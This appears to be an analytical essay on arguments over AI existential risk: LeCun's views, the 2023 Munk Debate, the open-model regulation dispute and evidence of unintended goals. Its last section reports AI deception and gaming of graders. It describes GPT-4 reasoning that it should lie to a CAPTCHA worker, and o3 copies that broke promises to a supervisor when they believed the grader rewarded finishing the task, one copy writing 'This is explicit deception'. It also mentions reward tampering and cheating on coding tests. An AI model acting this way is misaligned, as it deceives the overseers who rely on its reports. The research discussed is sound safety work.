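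A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. LeCun argued in the MIT slides that if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded that such models were "doomed", and that nobody could make them factual or controllable without a major redesign.

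The formula is correct only if errors are independent and a model can never recover from one. Models can now notice and correct mistakes, and they have solved open mathematical problems that require long chains of reasoning. In 2023 LeCun listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models were not good for. According to the Korean news site iNews24, he told reporters in Seoul in October 2026 that AI was only replaying human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. He also said that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with calling them intrinsically unsafe.

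LeCun's five-year forecast looks likely to be wrong, since about a year and a half remains and language models still lead the field. That matters for the dominance argument because a language model has no separate intrinsic cost in which a builder could write its drives. It gets its goals from training and from people's instructions. LeCun told Forlini that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in were "totally preventable", but by his own account of the break-in, the agents did damage without any wish to dominate, much like Russell's coffee robot.

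LeCun has staked his career on the alternative. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the funding of his company, AMI Labs, at $1.03 billion. According to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026), he told a Paris conference in July that language models were useful but would not lead to real intelligence. He argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online.

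The results so far are early. Tech Times reported that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the aim behind JEPA but showed that current models remained brittle. Outsiders may find it hard to judge progress since then, because AMI Labs and its rivals keep much of their work secret, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). In Seoul, LeCun was still saying that robots would in future need a system that predicts the results of its actions. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets.

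## The Munk Debate of June 2023

On 22 June 2023, at a sold-out Munk Debate in Toronto, LeCun and Mitchell opposed the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and Tegmark and Bengio supported it. The Munk Debates are a series on public questions, and the organisers poll the audience before and after each debate. The side that gains votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. Griffiths, who had interviewed all four speakers beforehand, moderated.

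The debate opened with six minutes from each speaker, followed by short rebuttals, about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements, according to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Von Wendt, a German novelist who writes about AI risk, described himself as "heavily biased" towards Tegmark and Bengio. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-generated summary of the recording, garbles some names and sentences but gives the order of the argument.

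### Tegmark on mistakes too large to survive

Tegmark spoke first and began with the engineering comparison. He argued that technology was growing exponentially more powerful and that its "blast radius" had grown too, from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons. In reply to LeCun's Twitter post on iterative refinement, he said the method works for weaker technologies but not for superhuman AI, because people cannot learn from a mistake that wipes them out.

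Suppose a technology becomes safe only after *k* serious failures, and humanity has a probability *q* of being unable to recover from each one. The chance that humanity recovers from all of them is (1 − *q*)^*k*. For aircraft *q* is zero, so the industry could keep learning from all 645 fatal jet accidents that Boeing counts. If AI also needed 645 failures and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unrecoverable, humanity would have about a 52 per cent chance of recovering from them all. At one in a million, the chance would be 99.94 per cent.

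Tegmark's objection is therefore correct in principle, but its force depends on *q*, which nobody knows. LeCun's plan to start with weak systems is meant to make most of the failures happen while *q* is still zero. Nuclear weapons, one of Tegmark's own examples, also show that people can sometimes avoid a catastrophe without first learning from one. Governments have avoided a nuclear war between two armed states for eight decades through deterrence, treaties and some luck. But they knew from the start roughly what the weapons would do, which is not true of superhuman AI.

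On Scarfe's machine learning podcast, MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster criticised Tegmark for giving no credible mechanism by which AI would cause destruction on this scale. The criticism is fair for his argument about the blast radius, since a trend in weapons does not show what a computer program could do. However, Tegmark did describe three routes to disaster, which he had also explained to Griffiths before the debate.

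- Rogue AI relentlessly pursues a goal that does not match ours. Tegmark compared this to people who cut down a rainforest for money and drive species extinct as a by-product.
- In malicious use, the AI obeys its owner completely, but the owner is someone like a mass shooter and tells it to kill as many people as possible.
- In the third route, AI outcompetes people. Companies that replace their workers and then their chief executives with AI beat those that do not, as do armies with AI generals and countries with AI governments, until people are neither needed nor in control.

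Only the first route relies on the species comparison. In the other two, every machine might do exactly what its owner asked, so engineers would have no malfunction to fix. Tegmark called the third route the most obvious and "remarkably little discussed". But competition does not always decide the outcome. He told Griffiths that biologists had given up human cloning even though there was money in it, and had helped get biological weapons banned in the 1970s.

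LeCun spoke next. He presented objective-driven AI as the way to make machines controllable and compared the work ahead to making turbojets safe. Bengio then argued that brains are machines and that computers have advantages over them. He said superhuman AI might be a few years or a few decades away, and stressed that people could lose control of their future without going extinct.

### Mitchell's case against both comparisons

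Mitchell had argued a similar case in February 2021, when she debated Stuart Russell on a Munk Debates podcast about whether the quest for true AI was "one of the great existential risks of our time", according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). In Toronto she considered three ways AI might destroy humanity: a machine might be malevolent, it might misunderstand its instructions, or people might use it to commit genocide. She found none of them realistic for the foreseeable future.

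When discussing malevolent machines, Mitchell told Griffiths that AI systems "have no desires" and are tools that people use. If so, the species comparison fails because a tool does not compete with anyone. The engineering comparison also has little relevance, since it concerns how to make a very powerful machine safe and Mitchell thought nobody was close to building such a machine. She was more worried about people using today's tools badly.

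Mitchell thought that people see minds in chatbots because chatbots use human language. Her example was a *New York Times* story that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. She found that a person had suggested the hiring site, typed everything in and guided the model with prompts, and that GPT-4 could not use the web. She was right that GPT-4 had not done this independently. But OpenAI reported that the model, when asked to reason aloud, wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

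Mitchell also doubted that such systems would soon match people. People have bodies and experiment on the world from infancy, so they know a great deal that nobody writes down, whereas a language model learns passively from text. Human intelligence is also adapted to human needs and social life. She thought people used the word "superintelligence" without a clear idea of what it meant. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had wrongly predicted superintelligent machines.

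But a machine can pursue a goal without having desires, as a chess program does, so Mitchell's argument holds only if AI systems do not pursue goals on their own. That was largely true of chatbots in 2023 but is much less true of the agents that companies have built since.

Failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but not to conclude that the event will never happen. Tegmark pointed out that researchers had also been wrong in the other direction, since most had thought AI would take decades to master language. AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, so Mitchell's doubts about their abilities look weaker now than they did at the debate.

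She took the genocidal group more seriously, and told Griffiths that bad actors were "the only plausible" route. But she argued that information about weapons is already online, and that an attack would have to get past many layers of institutions and technology. The Black Death gives her argument some support, since it killed at least a third of Europe's people and European society recovered. However, a capable AI working for such a group could look for ways round people's defences, which the plague did not do, and could also supply the expertise that most would-be attackers lack.

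### Understanding what people want

Mitchell called the second scenario the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. Bengio's AI that kills people to fix climate change is an example. She argued that a machine smarter than humans in all respects would understand why people had made the request and that they did not want to die. In her view, a machine that didn't understand this would not be superintelligent, and giving it unlimited autonomy and resources would make no sense.

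This is a good objection to stories in which a brilliant machine takes an instruction too literally. Even current chatbots understand that someone who asks for help with climate change does not want to be killed. But a machine can understand what people want without wanting it too. In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes noted that "common sense" covers both knowing facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and caring about right and wrong, such as not murdering a friend for his belongings. Some intelligent sociopaths know that other people object to murder, but this knowledge does not motivate them.

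Mitchell also said that intelligence includes insight into one's own goals and the likely effects of one's actions. Such insight can change a person's goal, but usually because the goal conflicts with something else the person wants. A smoker who learns about lung cancer may try to quit because she wants to live. A machine that learned its plan would kill people would have a reason to stop only if their deaths would frustrate a goal it already had.

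Her argument works much better for a machine whose goal is to do what people mean, because such a machine would serve them better the more it understood. But developers would first have to give it that goal, and the alignment problem is whether they can do so reliably.

One of von Wendt's readers thought that Tegmark and Bengio had missed a chance to make this reply on stage. Tegmark came close to making it later, when the discussion turned to whether intelligence is good in itself. He called intelligence a tool and said that Hitler would have been worse if he had been smarter. He argued that it was naive to expect AI to care about people just because it was intelligent, and gave the extinct mammoths as an example.

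Researchers disagree about how much hunting and a warming climate each contributed to the mammoths' extinction. Tegmark's example doesn't depend on the answer, because the people who hunted mammoths were far more intelligent than the animals and killed them anyway. It is a good counterexample to the idea that intelligence automatically brings concern for weaker creatures. But like the gorilla comparison, it has no counterpart to AI's designers, so it doesn't show that AI will lack such concern.

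### A machine as smart as a mouse

In his rebuttal, LeCun said that nobody could disprove the disaster scenarios but that the risk was negligible. Under the gradual approach he had described to Griffiths, engineers would start with a machine about as smart as a mouse and check that it behaved properly before building a smarter one.

It is hard to say which machine would count as mouse-level. When Griffiths mentioned LeCun's view that current systems were roughly as intelligent as a rat, Tegmark answered that rats cannot translate English into Chinese. GPT-4 was worse than a mouse at navigating a room and better than most people at languages. AI abilities have not developed in the order they evolved in animals, so a system might become good at persuasion or programming while its makers still considered it less intelligent than a cat. LeCun could reply that his own design would learn about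 the physical world first, as animals do, but his plan would then offer little guidance on language models.

On the point about disproof, Bengio said that nobody can disprove that a teapot is orbiting between Jupiter and Saturn, but that there is clear evidence that AI systems are becoming more intelligent. He added that LeCun must believe there was a safety problem, since he had been proposing solutions to it.

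The remark was clever, but LeCun's position was consistent, because someone can believe both that a machine without safeguards would be dangerous and that engineers will add them. Byrnes compared the disagreement to two views of fire. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, so an outsider may not see them as much of a threat, but they rarely spread because people like the fire chief think about them constantly. LeCun was estimating the risk left after the safety work, while Bengio was describing the risk that made the work necessary.

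The fire chief's confidence comes from equipment and building codes that have worked in thousands of fires. LeCun had no such record for objective-driven AI, so Bengio had good reason not to consider the problem solved.

### Asteroids and probabilities

Tegmark pressed his opponents on how likely they thought a disaster was. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million, according to von Wendt. Mitchell would not give a number. She accepted that the risk was not zero but thought it very low.

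Tegmark's figure makes most sense as a yearly risk, since an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs strikes about once every 100 million years. Over 50 years, the chance would be 1 in 2 million. Byrnes believed that the chance of AI causing human extinction within those 50 years was more than 10 per cent, at least 200,000 times higher.

Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk from craters and telescope surveys. There is no similar record for superhuman AI, so a very low estimate has to come from an argument that is almost certainly right. LeCun expected machines to reach human-level intelligence and thought people would control them, while Mitchell thought such machines were too far off to worry about. A listener might be 90 per cent sure that Mitchell was right about the next 50 years and, if she was wrong, 90 per cent sure that LeCun was right about control. That listener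 would still put the chance of an uncontrolled superhuman AI in that period at 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

Not every loss of control would end in catastrophe, so the existential risk would be lower than the chance of losing control. But that chance would fall to 1 in 2 million only if the listener gave each of them about a 1 in 1,400 chance of being wrong, and neither gave the audience grounds for that much confidence.

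The figures on the other side were also uncertain. Von Wendt first reported that Bengio had put the existential risk at 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying the estimate was for the arrival of superhuman AI. He had got it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. The existential risk would be that estimate multiplied by the chance that superhuman AI leads to catastrophe. If that chance were 10 per cent, the risk would be 1 to 5 per cent.

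The resolution did not specify how large a risk had to be to count as a threat. Tegmark told the audience that any chance above zero was enough. That standard was too easy to meet, because Mitchell had already conceded that the risk was above zero, and an asteroid would also qualify as a threat. She wanted evidence of a reasonable risk in the foreseeable future. Under a literal reading of the resolution, the two sides could have agreed about every probability and still voted differently.

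### What the speakers were arguing about

Byrnes listed five ways in which the two sides talked past each other. One was their disagreement about whether to count future safety work. Another, he thought, was that they kept changing the subject to dates. The resolution mentioned no date or particular kind of AI, but the speakers spent much of their time on how soon superhuman AI would come and whether language models would lead to it. Byrnes wrote that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. This is a fair criticism of Mitchell's argument that the danger is far off, although a meteor with a known path is much easier to predict than an invention.

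The debaters also strayed into policy. Tegmark wanted AI companies to prove that powerful systems were safe before releasing them, as drug companies must with new medicines, while LeCun argued for open development. Byrnes pointed out that people can agree about a danger and disagree about the remedy. He considered AI a very big existential risk but weakly opposed the proposed ban on training large models.

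Mitchell said in both her opening and closing statements that talk of existential risk distracted from harms AI was already causing, such as disinformation and bias. She compared such talk to unfounded fears about vaccines, which could lead people to restrict something useful. Byrnes replied that by this reasoning every problem distracts from every other. He added that some present and future harms have a common cause, which is that people cannot easily inspect what a large network has learned. His best reply was that Mitchell's argument assumed the answer to the question under debate. Attention to the risk would be wasted if the risk was negligible but justified if it was 10 per cent, even if other problems then got less attention.

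Byrnes also complained that both sides used arguments partly to convey an attitude, which he thought was probably a good strategy for winning a debate but a poor way to find the truth.

Byrnes also disagreed with Mitchell about what counts as evidence. She wanted claims of existential risk to rest on science and data, and Scarfe and Foster agreed with her. Byrnes imagined astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships come closer each year. Nobody could produce a tested mathematical model of the danger, he argued, but it would be absurd to call it negligible. He suggested that the nearest thing to data would be the fact that species on Earth have sometimes wiped each other out, and he thought advanced AI would have a lot in common with a new intelligent species.

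This is a version of the species comparison, and Mitchell would probably reject its first premise, because the astronomers can see the spaceships and she saw no sign that superhuman AI was coming. Byrnes shows that people can have good reason to worry without a tested model, but he assumes that the newcomers have goals of their own, which was one of the points in dispute.

### The votes

At the start, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the resolution and 33 per cent disagreed. Ninety-two per cent said the debate might change their minds, a figure Griffiths called extraordinary and possibly a record. The voting system failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, provisionally called the result a draw, and said that ticket buyers would receive a ballot by email. Von Wendt counted the raised hands visible behind the stage in the video and also found almost a tie.

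An early result put the vote at 61 per cent to 39, but the final tally was 64 to 36. LeCun and Mitchell won on the swing, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the swing as three points, and Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives it as four. Rounding could explain the difference, since a fall from 67.4 to 63.5 per cent is nearly four points but would appear as a fall from 67 to 64.

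Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but the net change was 3 percentage points. If 10 per cent had moved against the resolution and 7 per cent towards it, the net change would have been the same, but 17 per cent would have changed their minds.

Even the direction of the swing is doubtful. Von Wendt noted that nobody knew how many people had answered the email. If 2,500 people voted in the hall and 500 by email, and both groups were random samples of the same population, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 points, more than the swing. But those who answered the email were not a random sample, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The early and final results also differed by three points, as much as the final result differed from the opening vote.

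Even a better vote would have measured only which pair was more persuasive to people who had bought tickets to a debate about AI in Toronto, not what the general public thought, let alone who was right. Small swings are common in this series. In 11 of the 26 earlier Munk debates with a recorded swing, the audience moved by three points or less.

Von Wendt assumed that Tegmark and Bengio had been less convincing than he had hoped. In explanations he called highly speculative, he suggested that Mitchell's outright dismissal of the risk had made LeCun look moderate, and that "people have always been afraid of technology" was easier to follow than an argument about instrumental subgoals. Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'* was more critical of LeCun, objecting that he was asking the public to trust him about safety when other experts had been sure of their inventions until those inventions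 killed people.

One of von Wendt's readers thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and regretted that the organisers had invited Tegmark. The reader still moved closer to Bengio's view, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had only made arguments the reader already knew and accepted.

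## The autumn 2023 dispute over regulation and open models

On 24 October 2023, four months after the Munk Debate, Bengio, Hinton and 22 other experts published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a joint position on what governments and companies should do about advanced AI. They wrote that nobody knew how to align AI reliably with complex values, so even well-meaning developers might build systems with goals they never intended, and that people might be unable to stop such a system if it were capable enough. The species comparison leads to the same conclusion, but the paper does not mention gorillas or extinct animals. Its nearest comparison is with computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine and that people have struggled to contain for decades.

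"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" called for controls that grow stricter as systems become more capable, with few for small, predictable models and academic research. Developers of the most powerful models would have to register them, report incidents and let regulators test for dangerous abilities before release. For future systems that might evade human control, the paper urged governments to be ready to license development, to pause it, and to require security strong enough to keep out another state's hackers.

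In July, Meta had released Llama 2, an *open model*, meaning that anyone can download its connection strengths and run or alter the model. A closed model such as GPT-4 runs on the company's computers, so the company can refuse requests, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. On 19 September, LeCun told a US Senate committee that he favoured the free exchange of code and trained models, according to NYU's *Testimony at the U.S. Senate*.

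### The exchanges of October and November

Earlier in October, LeCun had used Facebook to urge a "silent majority" of AI scientists to speak up against the warnings. According to VentureBeat, Bengio replied that nobody yet understood how to design safe, powerful AI, and he compared publishing such systems to handing out dangerous weapons. He granted that restricting access could not eliminate the risk but thought it would limit the harm.

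On 19 October LeCun applied the engineering comparison to policy, telling the Financial Times that regulating leading AI models now would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925. Today in the Markets reposted the interview. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* quotes him calling regulating research "incredibly counterproductive". The objection to his 1930 turbojet comparison applies here too, since governments were regulating aircraft well before jets existed.

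The argument then moved to X, formerly Twitter, and DailyAI collected many of the posts. On 29 October, days before a British government summit on AI safety, Tegmark thanked two political leaders for realising that the arguments for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were the ones lobbying. He accused them of attempting regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit themselves and shut out competitors, and said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them arguments to use. He wrote that if the "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, the result would be a catastrophe in which "a small number of companies will control AI".

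Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory Google Brain, had just made a harsher charge in an Australian newspaper, saying that large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open models. Hinton answered on 31 October that his leaving Google to speak freely did not fit Ng's theory. LeCun told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to put AI research "under lock and key", according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI and once Ng's student, said in Cambridge that he respectfully disagreed with Ng, Capital Brief reported.

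LeCun did not quite accuse the executives of dishonesty. He had praised Meta as a big company that was "not lying about AI existential risk", but added that lying was "a big word that I haven't used", according to VentureBeat. He thought some of the executives were sincerely worried but wrong.

A company's motive for giving a warning is weak evidence of whether the warning is true. The charge of commercial self-interest also doesn't fit Hinton, who had resigned from Google, or Bengio, who worked at a university. Meta itself stood to benefit from rules that left open models alone, and LeCun admitted to TIME that working there "colors my opinion, to some extent". His worry about concentrated power is more serious than the charge about motives, because even sincere people could write rules that only a few companies can afford to follow.

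Bengio was also worried about concentration of power, which on 2 November he called the "number two problem", after existential risk, in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). The two problems overlap, because if a few companies permanently controlled everyone else, that could itself be a drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### Agreement about dates

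In the same interview, Bengio complained that LeCun was dismissing a danger he could not rule out, since "nobody knows". But Bengio said LeCun accepted that human-level AI might be a few years to a few decades away, and added, "I completely agree with the timeline". In July, Bengio (2023) had told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that he, Hinton and LeCun all found a range of a few years to a couple of decades plausible.

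Both statements are Bengio's account of LeCun's view, and LeCun usually stressed the later end of the range. He told the Financial Times that the debate was very premature until someone had a design for a system that could rival a cat at learning. But he did not claim that human-level AI was centuries away, and a few decades is a short time for governments to agree on treaties and build up regulators.

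Technical opinions did not decide who was on which side either, since Bengio agreed with LeCun about the science and with Hinton about the policy. According to Bengio's testimony, Hinton thought the necessary ingredients for human-level AI were probably already known, while Bengio and LeCun thought something was still missing in reasoning. Bengio took the uncertainty as a reason for precautions. LeCun expected the builders to make AI safe as they went along, because it was not "some natural phenomenon beyond our control", as Futurism quotes him.

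### Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons

LeCun had asked on X whether open-source software could have stopped Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. On 31 October, Hinton replied, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," and added that this should be fine, since the good guys would always have bigger ones. LeCun had told Griffiths in June that good people would have more powerful AI because they were more numerous and better funded than bad actors. According to Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'*, LeCun answered Hinton that AI is "designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities", and that he did not see how the analogy was relevant.

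People can use a product for purposes its makers did not intend. Ammonium nitrate is made mostly to fertilise crops, but in 1995 a bomber used it to kill 168 people in Oklahoma City. The example also supports LeCun's argument, because farmers still buy the fertiliser. Hinton's joke leaves out how much people would lose without AI, whereas nobody loses anything by not having a nuclear weapon at home. AI also differs from bombs in defence, because a defender's AI can find and repair a security flaw before an attacker uses it, while a bigger bomb does not stop a smaller one.

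Hinton's argument is stronger for releases that nobody can reverse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that once a company publishes a model's connection strengths, it can neither monitor how people use them nor take them back. LeCun told TIME that open models had been around for several years without the massive misuse that people had predicted. He compared them to the printing press, which spread misinformation but was well worth having. The record he cited covers only weak models, and he conceded that "the trade-off is not a trade-off" for anyone who believes the risk is existential.

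The nuclear comparison differs from the species comparison because a bomb has no goals and the danger comes from whoever uses it. In his testimony, Bengio treated access to powerful AI and what that AI can do as separate things for governments to control. The species comparison mainly supports limits on what AI can do, such as keeping a system away from bank accounts and weapons. It supports restricting access less directly, because anyone who can alter a model can give it goals and let it act by itself.

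### Aircraft certificates and drug approval

Aircraft are among the most heavily certified products. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must show the regulator that the design meets detailed safety requirements. The factory and each finished aircraft then need their own approvals. Someone who expects AI to become safe as aircraft did could reasonably conclude that AI companies should need a licence before releasing a system.

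Tegmark based that conclusion on how medicines are regulated. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The regulator does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous. Under a similar rule for AI, LeCun's confidence that engineers will find a way to make AI safe would not be enough to justify releasing a system.

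But a drug trial works because researchers can give the drug to a few thousand volunteers and count how many are harmed. A capable AI might behave better during a trial than it would afterwards, a problem that drug trials don't have. And nobody could measure the risk of humanity losing control by letting it happen in some trials. An AI regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence, which makes the standard harder to apply than Tegmark's comparison suggests.

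Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors themselves drew on aviation in a revised version of their paper, which the journal *Science* published in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They asked developers to present safety cases, as companies do in aviation and medical devices. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within set limits. They also warned that this procedure might not be enough, and listed ways in which AI differs from other dangerous technologies, including its potential to act autonomously, behave adversarially and cause irreversible damage.

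The engineering comparison also fits open models less well than LeCun thought. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX because airlines knew where every aircraft was. The maker of an open model can publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. Openness does let outsiders look for faults, much as airlines learn from published accident reports, but that precedent gives little support for releasing the models themselves.

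### LeCun's line between research and products

LeCun's answer to the point about certificates was that "regulating product deployment is fine", as he wrote on 1 November, and that it was necessary in life-critical uses such as driving assistance. He opposed regulating research and development, particularly through "arbitrary limits on computation levels". Two days earlier, President Biden had ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but the order did not limit computation.

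The distinction is sensible, and aviation regulation makes a similar one. Boeing needs a certificate to sell an airliner but not to test a scale model of one in a wind tunnel. However, an American manufacturer needs a special certificate to fly a prototype, even purely for research, because it might crash and hurt someone. A drug company needs the regulator's permission before it first gives a new drug to people. In both industries, regulation starts when an experiment could hurt someone, which may be years before there is anything to sell.

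The case for licensing AI research depends on whether an experiment can do damage outside the laboratory. In 2023 LeCun could reasonably doubt that it could, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in a test. LeCun told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, that is a good reason for someone else to inspect their sandboxes.

Open models are also hard to classify under his distinction between research and products. Publishing one resembles publishing research, but anyone who downloads it has something ready to use. Rules on products would apply to a company that put the model in a car, but they would not stop a criminal from running it at home.

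### Many competing systems or a few

Someone could accept the species comparison and still want many AI systems instead of a few. If people could not control one very intelligent system, rival systems might, and no company would own the only one. Bengio himself proposed several decentralised laboratories to work on defences against rogue AI, but he wanted them highly secure and under international oversight, which differs greatly from releasing models openly.

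Suppose each of 100 independently built systems has a 1 per cent chance of ending up with harmful goals. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single system. If a rogue system would certainly succeed with no other systems to stop it, having 100 systems is safer than having one only if the others fail to stop the rogues less than about 1.6 per cent of the time. A fault common to all the systems would also disable the ones meant to stop the rogues.

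The history of other species gives little support to the idea that competition among AI systems would protect people. Humans have competed with one another throughout history, but this has not protected gorillas, whose forests rival loggers and farmers have cleared. Competing AI systems might likewise prevent any one of them from winning and still leave people unprotected.

### The law and the participants since 2023

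In November Ng published a letter, *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), urging governments not to outlaw open-source software or stifle its development. Later that month, as negotiators were finishing the European Union's AI Act, Hinton, LeCun, Ng and Tegmark argued on X again about whether neural networks understand anything and how to regulate them. Marcus, in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, thought Tegmark had the better argument on regulation. The Act, as agreed in December, exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, a distinction LeCun had made. But it also places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including open ones, and LeCun had objected to that kind of threshold.

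Hinton has since moved towards tighter restrictions. He had not signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but in October 2025 he and four other Nobel laureates backed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In August 2026, at a conference in Las Vegas, he used a comparison with cars to argue for regulation. He said the industry had spent a lot of money persuading people that regulation was the brakes, when it was really "like the steering wheel" (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). He also used the species comparison that week, warning of "new kinds of beings", according to IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* (2026).

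Ng repeated his charge about closed models on the same stage and objected to the story that AI is becoming "a separate species". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, pointed out that physicists publish most of their work openly while governments tightly control uranium. This is a better nuclear comparison than Hinton's because it separates knowledge from dangerous material. A trained model is still hard to classify because it is a file that anyone can copy, like a physics paper, but it can do some of the dangerous work itself.

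LeCun's position has not changed. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's closed models, he compared the decision to banning the printing press. On 22 November he wrote that Amodei had always hyped the dangers so that open models would become illegal and "he would stay in control". Seven weeks earlier LeCun had told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that such warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Anthropic says it never sought a ban on open models, according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). Amodei could be both deluded and hungry for control, but in 2023 LeCun had carefully distinguished people who sincerely feared AI from those who deliberately hyped its dangers.

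## Whether trained AI systems pursue goals their makers did not set

In 2023 the debaters had very little evidence about whether an AI system would develop goals that nobody had given it. Most chatbots at the time answered a question and stopped. Developers have since trained far more capable systems and run them as agents for hours at a time, so researchers can now look for such goals in actual systems.

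If the species comparison holds, training will produce unintended goals that survive attempts to remove them and matter more as systems become more capable. If the engineering comparison holds, faults will show up in use and shrink as developers correct each version. Both could seem to hold at once if developers removed the faults they could see while systems learned to hide others, because the published figures would still improve.

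An AI system can behave in unwanted ways without pursuing an unwanted goal, as when a chatbot invents a court case. To find a goal, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the system still pursues the same outcome. In a well-known experiment, a game-playing program learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program kept running to the right instead of towards it.

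### Models that try to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores the model's output to determine the reward. Developers hope the model will learn to do the task as intended, but it could instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for deception. They used saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of one training run, which included no safety training.

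Researchers trained two versions of each copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one version's documents, the grader liked one thing and OpenAI's leadership liked the opposite. The other version's documents swapped these preferences. If a model's behaviour changed to match the grader's supposed preference, it was following the grader. Stating the preference in the instructions might not have worked, because a capable model could have suspected a test.

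The preferences were trivial at first, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, copies of the model from later in training followed the grader's preferences more than earlier copies did, whether those preferences conflicted with the leadership's, the users' or a fictional European law. When the documents set users against the leadership and left out the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to everyone's wishes.

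The researchers then tested the model's honesty. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
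| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late copy recalled that the leadership treated broken promises as failures. It reasoned that the grader would only run tests on the code, wrote "This is explicit deception", and went ahead.

This looks like a goal that nobody set, because the late copy steered towards the grader's approval even when the researchers changed what earned it, and did so far more than the early copy. Someone who prefers the engineering comparison would point to the 9 per cent. When the late copy believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its word more reliably than the early copy, and developers can change what their graders reward. But that honesty would depend on the grader, and nothing in this result suggests that the model would stay honest where the grader is absent or easy to fool.

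Bengio worries about reward tampering, in which an AI system takes over the process that issues its reward. His worry starts with a system whose goal is to get a grader's approval, not to rule people.

The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also gave higher readings on two other models that Redwood Research, a safety group, had trained in a way that taught them to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a December post by the blogger vigji (2026), reported no such effect when the experiment was tried on the open model Olmo 3. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, since the model might not have learned what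 the invented documents said. Still, the evidence does not show that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

### Why a trait spreads in training

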